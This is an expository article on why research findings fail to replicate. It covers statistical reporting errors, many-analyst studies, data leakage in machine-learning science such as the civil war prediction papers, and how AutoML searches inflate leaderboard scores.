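The 64% of findings that failed to replicate were probably a mixture of false findings and inflated ones. The replications had an average power of 92%, meaning a 92% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original study had reported. If an effect is real but only half as large as reported, that chance drops to roughly 40%. A replication rate of 36% is therefore close to what we would see if nearly every effect were real but half as large as reported. The p-values of the failed replications are some evidence against that explanation. If all the effects were real, these p-values should have clustered not far above 0.05, but they were spread almost evenly up to 1, as they would be if there were no effects.

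The largest recent effort is SCORE, a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency programme covering the social and behavioural sciences. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, a SCORE study, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 49% of the papers replicated, meaning that the new result was significant and in the same direction as the original. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The replication rate depended heavily on the definition of success, ranging from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions. Tim Parker, a biologist who took no part in the project, told Zimmer (2026) of the New York Times that the low rate matched earlier, smaller studies.

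Some decline was bound to happen because the team repeated only positive results, and some results that pass a threshold do so by luck. Tyner and colleagues also warn that a failed replication does not prove the original wrong, since the two studies may differ in a way that nobody recognised as important.

### Did reporting errors rise as packages spread?

Results printed in psychology journals allow a crude check of whether researchers made more errors after statistical software packages became common. The journals ask authors to report each test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number that reflects the sample size) and the p-value. The first two determine the p-value, so anyone can recalculate it. For example, if a paper reports "t(28) = 1.90, p < .05", the correct p-value is about 0.07, so the result was not significant.

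Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, did this for 258,105 results from eight journals. They used statcheck, a program they wrote that some journals now run on submissions. Half of the articles with readable results had at least one p-value that did not match its test statistic, and 13% had a gross error, one that changed whether the result was significant. Of the individual p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent.

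In the five journals with records for the whole period from 1985 to 2013, the average share of inconsistent p-values in an article stayed flat or fell, and so did the share of gross errors. Both should have risen if packages had made their users steadily more careless. In two of the journals, one for social and one for experimental psychology, more articles came to contain at least one error. But the number of results per article in those journals had also grown, from between 10 and 15 to around 30, which gave each article more chances to contain a mistake.

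The other three journals stayed at about ten results per article, although their authors could buy the same software. So cheap computing does not by itself increase the number of published tests. It may still have led researchers to run more tests that they never reported, which nobody can count from published articles.

A flat or falling error rate is evidence against growing carelessness in reporting, but only weak evidence about judgement. A psychologist who ignores every assumption, runs ten regressions and reports the tenth will pass statcheck as long as the numbers agree. Statistical packages may also have hidden a decline in understanding, because copying an exact p-value from the screen takes less skill than looking it up in a printed table. Errors could therefore fall even as authors understood less. 1985 is also a late starting point, since SPSS had been on sale for 17 years by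 then.

An earlier study, *The life of p* (Leggett, Thomas and colleagues, 2013), compared two prominent psychology journals in 1965, before SPSS existed, and in 2005. In both years, more p-values fell at or just below 0.05 than would be expected, and the excess was much larger in 2005. Authors in 2005 were also more likely to report a p-value slightly above 0.05 as significant. Leggett and colleagues suggest that modern software and growing pressure to publish may explain the change. With only two years to compare, they could not separate these causes, because both grew over the same four decades.

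Both studies could be right if misreporting rose between 1965 and 1985 and then levelled off, and the rise would coincide with the arrival of packages. Alternatively, the 1965 comparison may have been too small to be reliable, as Nuijten and colleagues suspect. Lakens (2015) was sceptical of attempts to infer bad practice from the distribution of p-values. *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* found that negative results have been increasing rapidly too, which is another complication.

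A smaller finding from the statcheck survey may be better evidence about judgement. The median article with readable results had 11. If those were independent tests of effects that did not exist, the chance of at least one false positive would be 43%. Only 96 of the 30,717 articles in the sample (0.3%) contained the word "Bonferroni", the name of a correction for multiple tests that takes one division. Few authors seem to have made this correction, though the search would have missed other kinds, and some sets of tests don't need one.

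### Incentives, small samples, flexible analysis or weak training

Of the many causes researchers have proposed for the crisis, four are most relevant here: journals reward positive results, studies have too few participants, analysts have too much freedom to choose among analyses, and many researchers may not know enough statistics to see the danger. Only the last is about expertise, so the claim that statistical packages eroded expertise depends on how much of the crisis that cause explains.

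An invented example shows why it is hard to divide the blame. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. They detect 80% of the true ones with large samples and 40% with small samples. In the last two rows, they run three independent analyses of each idea and report the best one.

| Practice | Real effects found | False positives | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
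| Large samples, one analysis | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| Small samples, one analysis | 40 | 45 | 53% |
| Large samples, best of three | 99 | 128 | 56% |
| Small samples, best of three | 78 | 128 | 62% |

Small samples add 17 percentage points to the false share if researchers run one analysis, but only 6 if they run three. How much small samples contribute therefore depends on what else is going wrong. The table has no row for publication incentives, but they explain why readers see the positive results and not the hundreds of negative ones, and why anyone would run three analyses. Training could affect every row, since a researcher who understood the table might collect more data and commit to one analysis.

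The evidence that journals select for positive results is strong. Tyner and colleagues collected every claim in a sample of 200 papers and found that 90% were statistically significant. Researchers could honestly reach that figure only if almost all their ideas were true and almost all their studies were large enough to show it. Reporting errors also favour positive results. In the statcheck survey, 1.56% of the p-values reported as significant were grossly wrong, compared with 0.97% of those reported as non-significant. *Preventing statistical errors in scientific journals* (Nuijten, 2016) names publication bias as the most prominent possible cause. Some authors may round in their own favour, and others may not double-check a number they were hoping for.

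Another part of SCORE gives a rough measure of the effect of flexible analysis. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, gave the original data from 100 published studies to independent analysts. The analysts' median effect was 0.35 standard deviations, against 0.43 in the original papers. Sampling differences cannot explain the gap, because the data were the same. Effects shrank by about a fifth when someone else analysed the same data, and by more than half when Tyner and colleagues repeated studies with different data. This suggests that choices in the final analysis account for a minority of the shrinkage, and that lucky samples, which journals then selected, account for more. The comparison probably understates the effect of flexibility, because the new analysts had read the original papers, which may have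 steered them, and could not see participants, measures or whole experiments that the original researchers had left out.

Weak training is the hardest possible cause to assess. In the psychology replications, success had almost no correlation with the experience and expertise of either the original team (−0.07) or the replicating team (−0.10). The strength of the original evidence predicted success better, with a correlation of −0.33 between success and the original p-value. Economists usually study more statistics than psychologists, yet 43% of the economics papers in SCORE replicated, compared with 49% of the psychology papers. With only 24 economics papers, that difference means little, but the results show no sign that the better-trained field did better.

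These findings don't rule out poor training as a cause, because a weakness that everyone shares cannot show up as a difference between people. If hardly any psychologist in 2008 had learned what checking results early does to a p-value, senior and junior researchers would have made the same mistake. Skill also doesn't protect against a bad incentive, since a strong statistician who wants a significant result knows more ways to get one. On balance, the evidence favours incentives and small samples as the main causes of the crisis, with many false findings getting through because analysis was flexible. Statistical packages made that flexibility easy to use, but these studies can't show whether they also made researchers less able to recognise it.

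### Many analysts with the same data

A more direct way to test the value of expertise is to give many analysts the same data and the same question. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimates ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89 (slightly lower odds for darker-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds). Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. The 29 teams used 21 combinations of control variables. The analysts' level of expertise did not readily explain the differences in their results.

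Later researchers have challenged that last finding. In *One data set, many analysts* (2023), Kummerfeld and Jones found that teams whose peers had more confidence in them got more similar results, according to *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* (2025), a many-analyst study in epidemiology. Two sociologists also found that the teams had read the question in four different ways, so part of the spread came from answering different questions. But similar results are not necessarily more accurate, and we can't tell which teams came closest because nobody knows the true effect of skin colour on red cards in these data.

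Aczel and colleagues asked whether the red-card data were a special case. They had 457 analysts reanalyze data from 100 studies, with at least five analyses per study and 504 in total. Only 34% of the new effect sizes were within 0.05 of the original, though 74% of the analyses reached the original conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. For about a third of the studies, every analyst reached the original conclusion.

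Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise higher were no more likely to match the original result. Analyses that peers rated as medium quality agreed with the original conclusion slightly more often than those rated as high quality. However, most analysts put themselves near the top of the expertise scale, so there were few beginners to compare them with. Matching a published result is also a poor measure of being right when half of such results fail to replicate. In addition, the analysts were doing their own analyses, whereas a reviewer has to find what is wrong with someone else's, and no study in this line planted errors to see who would notice them.

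The epidemiology study is unusual because some of its answers were clearly better than others. Its organisers gave 16 groups a European survey that follows people over many years, and asked how marital status influences heart attacks and strokes. Half of the 24 analysts were mathematicians or statisticians, and six were professors. Ten groups followed people forward in time. The other six relied wholly or partly on snapshots, comparing people who had already had a heart attack or stroke with those who had not. When the organisers tried both approaches, they found that people who had never married had about 24% less risk than married people in a snapshot, but 10% more risk when followed over time.

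The snapshot misleads because never-married men are more likely to die after a heart attack, and men who died are missing from the survey. Patient deaths cause the same problem in the readmission data. The organisers partly blame their own wording and the survey's complexity, and they note that a snapshot is easier to analyse.

The groups also left much of the checking undone. Several used a Cox model, a standard method for analysing the time until an event, which assumes that the ratio between the risks of two sets of people stays constant over time. None of them tested this assumption, although R, SAS and Stata all have a built-in test for it. When two people had heart attacks at the same recorded time, all but one of the analysts used the package's default method for handling the tie.

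## Data leakage in research that uses machine learning

Conflicting answers from many analysts studying the same data suggest that someone has made a mistake, but data leakage usually gives no such hint. Information that a model would not have in real use, such as the final diagnosis codes in the hospital data, raises its measured score. Developers look for a bug when a program crashes or a score is absurdly low, but they have little reason to look when the score jumps from 0.75 to 0.95 and they have a result to publish. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) lists the usual symptoms of leakage as unusually high accuracy, overly smooth learning curves and few confusions between classes, but a very good model has the same symptoms.

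Data leakage is most serious in research where the model's score is itself the evidence, for instance when political scientists conclude that civil wars are predictable because a model predicted them. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) explain that such research is more exposed than other uses of machine learning because scientists usually have all the data from the start and may never try the published model on anything new. Companies can release a model on a small scale to see whether it works, and the organisers of modelling competitions withhold the test set from entrants.

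### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types.

| What goes wrong | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data mix | No test set | A developer fits and measures a model on the same patients. |
| Training and test data mix | Joint preprocessing | An analyst estimates missing weights from all patients, including those in the test set. |
| Training and test data mix | Joint feature selection | An analyst picks the blood tests that best track readmission in all patients, then divides the data. |
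| Training and test data mix | Duplicates | The same record is in both the training set and the test set. |
| The model has a feature it should not have | Illegitimate feature | A model predicts high blood pressure from the drugs that treat it. |
| The test set does not match the claim | Temporal leakage | A model learns from data for 2020 and "predicts" 2015. |
| The test set does not match the claim | Non-independence | Tissue images from one patient are in both sets, but the claim is about new patients. |
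| The test set does not match the claim | Sampling bias | A study of autism diagnosis leaves out the borderline cases. |

Some of these are textbook mistakes. A programmer can find exact duplicates with one command, but near-copies are harder to find. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (Soltaniani, 2026) raises the problem for SecretBench, a large dataset for training models to spot secrets that programmers have left in their code. The dataset comes from the code-sharing site GitHub, where the same code can appear in many places. Recognising an illegitimate feature takes knowledge of the subject, and Kapoor and Narayanan didn't divide that type any further because whether a feature is legitimate depends so much on the problem. Non-independence can be an open research problem, since nobody may know which samples are related.

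This definition is broad. Earlier writers had not counted sampling bias as leakage, for example. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also creates a false link between features and outcome and inflates the score, but including it increases their count of affected papers.

### A near-perfect score from random numbers

*The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a textbook by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman, contains the best-known demonstration of leakage. A programmer who posts as devmacrile quotes the passage and tries to reproduce it. The data describe 50 people, 25 in each of two classes, with 5,000 columns of random numbers. The columns are unrelated to the classes, so any model will be wrong about half the time on new people.

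The analyst first calculates how strongly each column correlates with the classes across all 50 people and keeps the 100 columns with the highest correlations. The analyst then runs five-fold cross-validation by dividing the people into five groups of ten, fitting the model on four groups, testing it on the fifth, and repeating this until every group has been the test group. The model gives each person the class of the most similar person in the training data. Over 50 simulations, its average error was 3%.

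The error is so low because the analyst chose the columns using everyone, including the people in the test group. With 50 people, the correlation between two unrelated columns typically differs from zero by about 1/√49, or 0.14. Among 5,000 columns, around 100 will reach a correlation of roughly 0.3 with the classes by chance, and the analyst keeps those. Because these correlations were found in all 50 people, they are still present in any ten of them. In a test group of ten, the chosen columns had an average correlation of about 0.28 with the classes, whereas in ten new people it would be zero. Each column predicts the class only weakly, but 100 of them combined nearly always predict it correctly in the test group.

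The analyst can fix this by moving the selection inside the cross-validation loop. In each round, the analyst first sets ten people aside, then picks the best 100 columns using only the other 40, fits the model and tests it on the ten. The chosen columns still match the outcome by chance among the 40, but that match doesn't extend to the ten. Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation*, a set of course notes, makes this change in a similar simulation with 200 people and 1,000 random "genes", and the estimated error is close to the correct 50%.

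Both analysts could truthfully write that they selected 100 features and evaluated the model with five-fold cross-validation. Their code differs only in the order of two steps, and a reader of the paper would probably never see the code.

### Which leaks matter most

The textbook example is extreme, with 100 columns for every person. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) ran leaky and clean versions of the same analyses on up to 2,047 real datasets and compared their AUCs. Selecting features on all the data made almost no difference in datasets with an ordinary ratio of columns to rows. In 49 datasets with more than one column for every ten rows, it raised the AUC by 0.018 on average.

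Other leaks had larger effects. Comparing several models on the test data and reporting the best one raised the AUC by 0.040 on average, and inflated the score in 92% of datasets. Running the same model with ten random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices) and keeping the best run added 0.045. This is like reporting the best of twenty regressions, and it did the most harm in small datasets. The gain from picking a lucky seed had disappeared by 5,000 rows. Duplicates could add more than 0.07 in the worst settings, mainly with models flexible enough to memorise individual rows. All of these datasets were tables, so the effects may differ in size for images or text.

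Experts also commit the mildest leaks in Roth's results. The textbook that warns against selecting features on all the data also says that analysts may first use all the data to pick the columns that vary most, because this step ignores the classes. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, showed that even this step can bias the score substantially in either direction. They also looked at 20 papers in *Science* that used cross-validation and found that seven had done some preprocessing of this kind on the whole dataset. The user guide for LIBSVM, a popular machine-learning package, told people to rescale all their data before splitting it.

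Roth found that steps such as rescaling all the data changed the AUC by no more than 0.005. This is compatible with Moscovich and Rosset's result, since they were most concerned about small samples with many columns. A count of papers with leakage can include some where the leak changed nothing and others where it produced the whole result.

### A survey of 17 fields

The most widely quoted count of affected papers is 294, across 17 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan added up the affected papers from 22 articles in which researchers had reported errors in their own fields, including medicine, genomics, satellite imaging and software engineering. They did not check all 294 papers themselves. All 22 articles described leakage.

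The total does not show how common leakage is. Fields use different names for the same mistakes, so Kapoor and Narayanan could not search systematically and did not claim to have a representative sample. Some of the articles discuss a single paper already found to be faulty. Error rates varied widely among those that reviewed many papers. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, the project's website, lists errors in 17 of 17 papers in satellite imaging, 48 of 71 in clinical epidemiology and 11 of 58 in software engineering. Kapoor and Narayanan call their total a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers but not the code.

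The total also depends on which errors count. An earlier version, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), reported 329 papers from only 20 articles. The entries on the website show that the total dropped because the figure for radiology fell from 62 papers to 16 and the one for computer security from 30 to 22, which outweighed the 19 papers added by two more articles on brain imaging. Presumably some of the removed papers had problems other than leakage.

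By May 2024 the website listed 648 papers from 41 articles in 30 fields. One review of legal research supplied 156 of them. The total has more than doubled since 2023, but that may not mean leakage has become more common, since more people have looked for it.

### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan examined one field themselves, civil war prediction. Political scientists have long estimated the risk of civil war with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features, such as national income, into a probability. In its basic form, each feature can only steadily raise or steadily lower the estimated risk as it increases. Newer methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, can also detect effects that appear only within a narrow range of a feature or in unusual combinations of features. From 2016 on, several papers claimed that these newer models predicted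 civil war far better than logistic regression.

Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers published between January 2016 and May 2021 and found 124, of which 15 predicted civil war and tested the model on separate data. Twelve of those shared their complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan checked the code and found leakage in four papers, all from leading journals. These were the only four that claimed complex models did better than logistic regression.

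The table compares the best complex model in each paper with the best logistic regression, before and after correction. The scores are AUCs, except in the last paper, which used accuracy.

| Paper | Complex, reported | Logistic, reported | Complex, corrected | Logistic, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
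| Yu Wang (2019) | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.972 |

In the first paper, by Muchlinski and colleagues, more than 95% of the values in the test set were missing, which they did not mention, and 70 of the 90 features had no values at all. They filled the gaps with rfImpute, an R function that estimates missing values from the rest of the table. They gave it the training and test data together, including the column that recorded war or peace, so the filled-in features contained information about the outcomes the random forest was then supposed to predict. When Kapoor and Narayanan simulated this, accuracy on the supposedly unseen data rose as they deleted more of the real values. The leak also favoured the random forest over logistic regression, because the filled-in values for peaceful years fell within a narrow range, which a random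 forest can learn to recognise but logistic regression cannot.

The leak then spread to other papers. Colaresi and Mahmood reused a dataset whose missing values Muchlinski and colleagues had already filled in, and so did Wang in a critique of Muchlinski and colleagues' paper. Another published critique, about mistakes in cross-validation, also missed the leak. Muchlinski and colleagues revised their code in response to both critiques, but the leak remained.

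Kaufman and colleagues made a different mistake by including several features that recorded whether a civil war was starting or under way. After correction, their best complex model was right 97.4% of the time, compared with 97.5% for predicting that each country would have the same outcome as the year before.

The corrected scores are rough. Most of the values in Muchlinski's test set are still estimates, though they no longer depend on the answers. Civil wars are also rare, so a score can be based on very few. One of the other eight papers reported an AUC of 0.85 from a test set with 11 outbreaks of war, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95. Complex models may still help, but these four papers no longer show that they do.

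It is probably not a coincidence that the leaks were in the papers with the most striking claims. A leak can easily produce a surprisingly good score, and journals favor surprising results. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, nobody could have caught any of the four leaks by reading the paper. They propose that authors fill in a questionnaire about leakage, called a model info sheet.

### Are easy tools to blame?

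Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that machine learning appeals to scientists partly because off-the-shelf tools let them build models without expertise, and that this has spread common mistakes to every field that uses it. If they are right, leakage would be a clear case of the entry effect.

They support the point about tools with one news article, Science's *Bringing machine learning to the masses* (2019). It describes researchers who took up machine learning because new software made it easy, including a string theorist and a biologist who sorts flatworms. It warns that novices might not notice problems with their data or models, and gives a good example but no error rates. Tim Kraska of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was demonstrating Northstar, a drag-and-drop tool, on the records of 60,000 critical care patients. Within a few clicks he had models that predicted heart failure,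 but one of them relied on ischemia, a poor blood supply to the heart that doctors often diagnose along with heart failure. Kraska called this "almost like cheating" and removed the ischemia column. Someone who knew less about the data might have kept it.

*Don't Push the Button!* (2024) also argues that push-button tools give more people access to machine learning but lead to leakage, though the argument is conceptual. Elsewhere in their article, Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on weak reporting standards, and they list hype, publication bias and a lack of standard procedures alongside inadequate expertise.

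Trained machine-learning researchers often leak data too, which suggests that inexperience is not the main cause. The project's website lists 22 out of 30 papers in computer security as having leakage. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found leakage in 57% of the papers it considered on language models in security. Part of the reason is that language models train on huge snapshots of the internet, which may contain the test examples. In an experiment with models that look for security flaws in code, adding 20% of the test set to the training data raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that the image collections researchers use for training contained test images from every benchmark it examined, up to 10% in the worst case. Narayanan, a computer scientist, admits on the project's website to several reproducibility failures in his own applied machine-learning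 work and expects more, though he does not say whether leakage caused them.

None of these studies compares people who use easy tools with people who write their own code, so beginners may still cause leakage more often than experts. The political scientists wrote code in R rather than using push-button tools, and they knew how to analyse data, but most of their field's methods were for explaining past wars. Filling in missing values across the whole dataset before starting can be reasonable when the aim is to explain something, but it causes leakage when the aim is to predict. The political scientists had moved into work with different rules, and there is no sign that they had lost a skill.

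Tools can also make leakage more or less likely, whoever uses them. The function that Muchlinski and colleagues used could not mark which rows belonged to the test set, and Kapoor and Narayanan had to switch to another package to correct the analysis. But scikit-learn, a popular Python library, can repeat every preprocessing step inside each round of cross-validation. A beginner who uses that feature may avoid a leak that an expert would introduce by preprocessing the data by hand.

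Expertise has a clearer role in finding leaks. Kapoor and Narayanan are computer scientists whose project began in a graduate seminar on the limits of prediction, so they had reason to doubt near-perfect forecasts of war. They also had the code and the time to run it. The two earlier critiques identified other faults in the same paper but not the leak, so skill alone wasn't sufficient. Even a skilled reviewer could not have run the same check on the three papers whose materials were not all shared.

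Researchers have started to automate some of this checking. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) adds leakage warnings and suggested fixes to a code editor. Roth describes another program, by Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković, that follows training and test rows through the code to see where they mix. Of the leaks it reported, 93% were real, but that figure doesn't measure how many it missed. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) notes that pipelines now have more preprocessing steps, each of which can leak information, and AI agents increasingly write those steps. Checking the code alone won't reveal that a column called "medication" lists drugs that doctors prescribed after the diagnosis.

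## How automated machine learning works and what its users check

An AutoML tool takes over many of the steps where data leakage happens. It fills in missing values, picks features, fits models and compares them, and if its developers put those steps in the right order, users can't get the order wrong. But the tool tries far more models than a person would, and its users see less of what happened to their data.

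### From a table to a leaderboard

Suppose an analyst at the hospital uploads its readmission records to an AutoML tool as a table with one row per stay. The analyst names the column to predict, chooses a score such as AUC and sets a time limit. The tool detects which columns contain numbers and which contain categories, then splits the rows into parts for fitting and parts for validation.

Next the tool assembles candidate pipelines. One might fill each missing value with the column's average and fit a random forest of 500 trees. Another might use the column's most common value instead, drop half the columns and fit a logistic regression. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before fitting, such as the number of trees. A random forest with five hyperparameters and ten possible values for each has 100,000 versions, so the tool can't try every pipeline.

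*Auto-WEKA* (2012) introduced one of the first systems to search algorithms and settings together, and named the task "combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization", or CASH. It treats the choice of algorithm as one more hyperparameter, so a single search can cover both. The tool looks for

(A*, λ*) = argmin (1/k) Σᵢ L(A_λ, Tᵢ, Vᵢ), over all A in 𝒜 and all λ in Λ_A

Here 𝒜 is the list of available algorithms and A is one of them. Λ_A is the set of hyperparameter settings that A accepts, λ is one choice from that set, and A_λ is A with those settings. The tool divides the data in k different ways, and Tᵢ and Vᵢ are the training and validation parts of the i-th division. L is the loss, which measures how badly A_λ does on Vᵢ after the tool has fitted it on Tᵢ. The loss could be the share of patients that the model gets wrong. The sum divided by k is the average validation loss,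 and "argmin" means the algorithm and settings that make this average smallest, which are written A* and λ*.

Auto-WEKA uses sequential model-based optimisation to search, according to *An Extensive Experimental Evaluation of Automated Machine Learning Methods* (2020). This method scores a few candidates and fits a rough model that predicts the loss from the settings. It then repeatedly tries a promising candidate and updates the rough model with the result until time runs out. Many tools then combine the predictions of several good candidates into an ensemble, using validation scores to decide which to include. The analyst gets a leaderboard with the best score at the top.

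The formula includes no check on the data. L compares predictions with whichever column the analyst named, so the search runs the same way even if readmission is a poor measure of illness. If the table includes diagnosis codes that staff finalised after discharge, pipelines that rely on them will have a lower loss, and the search will rank them higher.

Auto-WEKA covered the classification algorithms in WEKA, a free machine-learning package. Auto-sklearn and TPOT later did a similar job for scikit-learn, and TPOT could also vary which steps a pipeline contained. *Whither AutoML?* (Xin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) sorts the tools into open-source libraries, cloud services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and business platforms such as DataRobot. Amazon's service let users export the code, while Google's gave only high-level information about the final model. AI agents now write the pipeline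 code, so they are not limited to components that a developer listed in advance, and they can also do the data cleaning that AutoML mostly left to people. But like AutoML tools, they often choose between attempts by validation score.

### The best of 1,000 useless pipelines

Suppose the tool tries 1,000 pipelines on an outcome that is really a coin toss, so every pipeline has a true accuracy of 50%. It scores each one on 200 validation cases. A pipeline gets 100 of them right on average, and the standard error of its accuracy is

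√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. The scores roughly follow a bell curve. On such a curve, about one draw in 1,000 lands more than 3.1 standard errors above the average, so the highest of 1,000 draws should be somewhere near there. The expected maximum of 1,000 independent draws is in fact about 3.2 standard errors. The winner's expected score is therefore

0.50 + 3.2 × 0.035 ≈ 0.61

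The leaderboard lists a model's accuracy as 61%, but the model will be right only half the time on new patients. Reporting the best of many regressions inflates results in the same way, although here it happens without anyone seeking a flattering result, because the tool is designed to pick the highest score.

The table gives the winner's expected score for other numbers of pipelines and cases. The true accuracy is 50% throughout.

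| Pipelines tried | 200 cases | 2,000 cases | 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 52% | 51% |
| 100 | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 54% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 64% | 54% | 51% |

The best pipeline's validation score overstates its performance mainly when the validation set is small. With 200 cases, the score is five points too high even with ten pipelines, and trying 10,000 adds only nine more points. With 20,000 cases, the number of pipelines makes little difference.

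Many real pipelines are near-copies that make the same mistakes on the same cases, so their scores are not independent. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the winner's expected lead is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 lowers the 61% to about 58%, and a correlation of 0.9 lowers it to about 54%. Trying 1,000 similar pipelines therefore inflates the winning score less than trying 1,000 independent ones, but someone who knows only how many pipelines the tool tried can't say how much less.

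The search can still pick the right model. If one of the 1,000 pipelines had a true accuracy of 70%, it would nearly always beat the luckiest of the useless ones. The winner's score is too high, but an analyst can correct it with a test set that played no part in the choice. If all the pipelines are useless and the analyst scores the winner once on 200 new cases, its expected accuracy is 50%, give or take 3.5 points. If the analyst instead scores all 1,000 on the test set and keeps the best, the expected winning score is again 61%. Nor can the analyst use a test set to detect a faulty column that it shares with the training data.

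To check a leaderboard, a user needs to know at least three things: how many pipelines the tool tried, how many cases it scored them on, and whether the top score comes from data that was also used to choose the winner.

### The case for the tools

Between October 2019 and March 2020, Xin and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had used AutoML at work, in fields such as finance, health care and retail. Six had done machine-learning research, eight had formal training in applied machine learning, and only two were novices.

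The users rated the tools highly for ease and speed. One said that training a model needed less human intervention because there were fewer errors. Another had compared about 50 models in the time colleagues took to compare two or three by hand. A third valued the tool's records because data scientists often change jobs, and a successor can look up what they tried. Researchers also said the search corrected for their own habits by finding good models they would never have considered. Several users learned new techniques by reading the search history, but one who wanted to learn from a tool gave up because it revealed too little.

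The tools probably help beginners most by separating training data from test data by default, since a beginner might otherwise test a model on the data used to fit it. But a random split still fails when the same patient appears in several rows, unless someone tells the tool which rows belong together. One of the experienced users in the study also had to build test sets for time-ordered data by hand.

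Another argument is that automation leaves people more time for the question and the data. The users in this study spent about half their time preparing data and did about 80% of the preparation tasks by hand, so AutoML had not yet taken over the work where many failures begin. Xin and colleagues did not measure what people did with the time they saved. One novice spent longer than before because the tool suggested so many unfamiliar kinds of model to explore.

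*Fits and Starts* (Crisan and Fiore-Gartland, 2021) reports a different defence, drawn from interviews with 29 analysts and managers, mostly with high expertise, about automation in their organisations. One manager accepted that staff with doctorates would make better predictions than ordinary analysts, but said those staff were nearly always busy: "You can either do good or you can do nothing." This is a fair point about the entry effect, because an organisation may gain from models it would not otherwise have. Whether it does depends on how many are wrong and whether anyone notices.

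Other people in the same study doubted that anyone would. One expected that "People will make horrific mistakes and not realize they've made them." Another wanted to restrict AutoML to data scientists who had shown they knew what they were doing, and a third thought the tools were widening a gap in knowledge. These are mostly experts' opinions of people with less training. Only eight of the 29 participants were in teams that actively used AutoML, and nobody counted mistakes.

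### What users say they check

Many of the people Xin and colleagues interviewed said they built models by hand to compare with the automated ones. Six went back to manual development for their most important projects, where they had to justify each choice. One researcher could inspect every model architecture the tool had tried but still had "no idea what it's doing", and would not sign off on a model without having worked on it directly.

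For *AutoML in The Wild* (2023), Sun, Song and colleagues interviewed 19 AutoML users with two to 16 years of machine-learning experience between May and July 2022. Two of them called AutoML a "double black-box", because the tool hides how it found a model that is itself hard to understand. Three said they validated results by hand and two said they tracked the search process. Six made their own charts, partly to explain results to clients.

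A software engineer in finance compared AutoML's credit scores with those of the company's existing model, and suspected a problem if they differed a lot. This check would catch a badly broken model, but it would also flag a much better one and miss any fault the two models shared. A hand-built model would share a fault with AutoML's if its developer used the same leaky column.

Another engineer watched the training, validation and test curves to see whether they made sense. Such a check can reveal overfitting, but data leakage can make all three curves look excellent. If someone watches the test curve while choosing a model, the test set is no longer an independent check.

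Sometimes the tool doesn't report the scores users need to check a model. One data scientist remembered a platform that reported only precision, which for hospital readmission would be the share of flagged patients who do return. A model that correctly flags one patient and misses all the others who return has a precision of 100%. The data scientist knew which other scores were missing, but a beginner might have thought 100% was excellent.

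An experienced user in the study by Xin and colleagues reported that their tool flagged a column for leakage only if its correlation with the outcome was around 99.99%, so the user had to structure the data by hand to keep leaks out. Few leaks are that obvious, and no single diagnosis code in the hospital data, for example, would come anywhere near the threshold. A user who knows that the tool checks for leakage, but not how, may feel safer than someone with no such check.

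### What people without training leave out

Most of the people in these interviews had the training to be suspicious. *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models* (Yang, Suh and colleagues, 2018) studied people without that training. It draws on interviews with 14 people who were building models for their own purposes and had no degree in machine learning, statistics, mathematics or artificial intelligence. It also uses interviews with ten consultants whom such people had hired, and 98 survey responses from other non-experts.

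Almost all the non-experts treated percentage accuracy as the only measure of success, and none mentioned overfitting. When a model did badly, most added more data, and none had ever removed or simplified a feature. Nearly half of the survey respondents had tried only one algorithm. All 14 interviewees were sure their models were valid. Yang and colleagues found several who had put a model into use once its accuracy looked good, unaware of likely problems such as bias.

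The consultants described a very different process, in which they spent up to two months working out what to predict, set minimum standards for the data before training, and monitored a model for weeks after release. But this account is also self-reported, and the consultants sell this kind of careful work to clients. The researchers observed only two client meetings.

The contrast fits the entry effect, but it is less clear that easy tools caused it. Most of the non-experts were software engineers, and most preferred a code editor, where they could adapt scripts they found online. The consultants were the ones who liked drag-and-drop tools. Copying a working script lets people skip the reasoning behind it, much as using a menu does, so a rule against push-button tools would not have stopped the engineers from skipping it.

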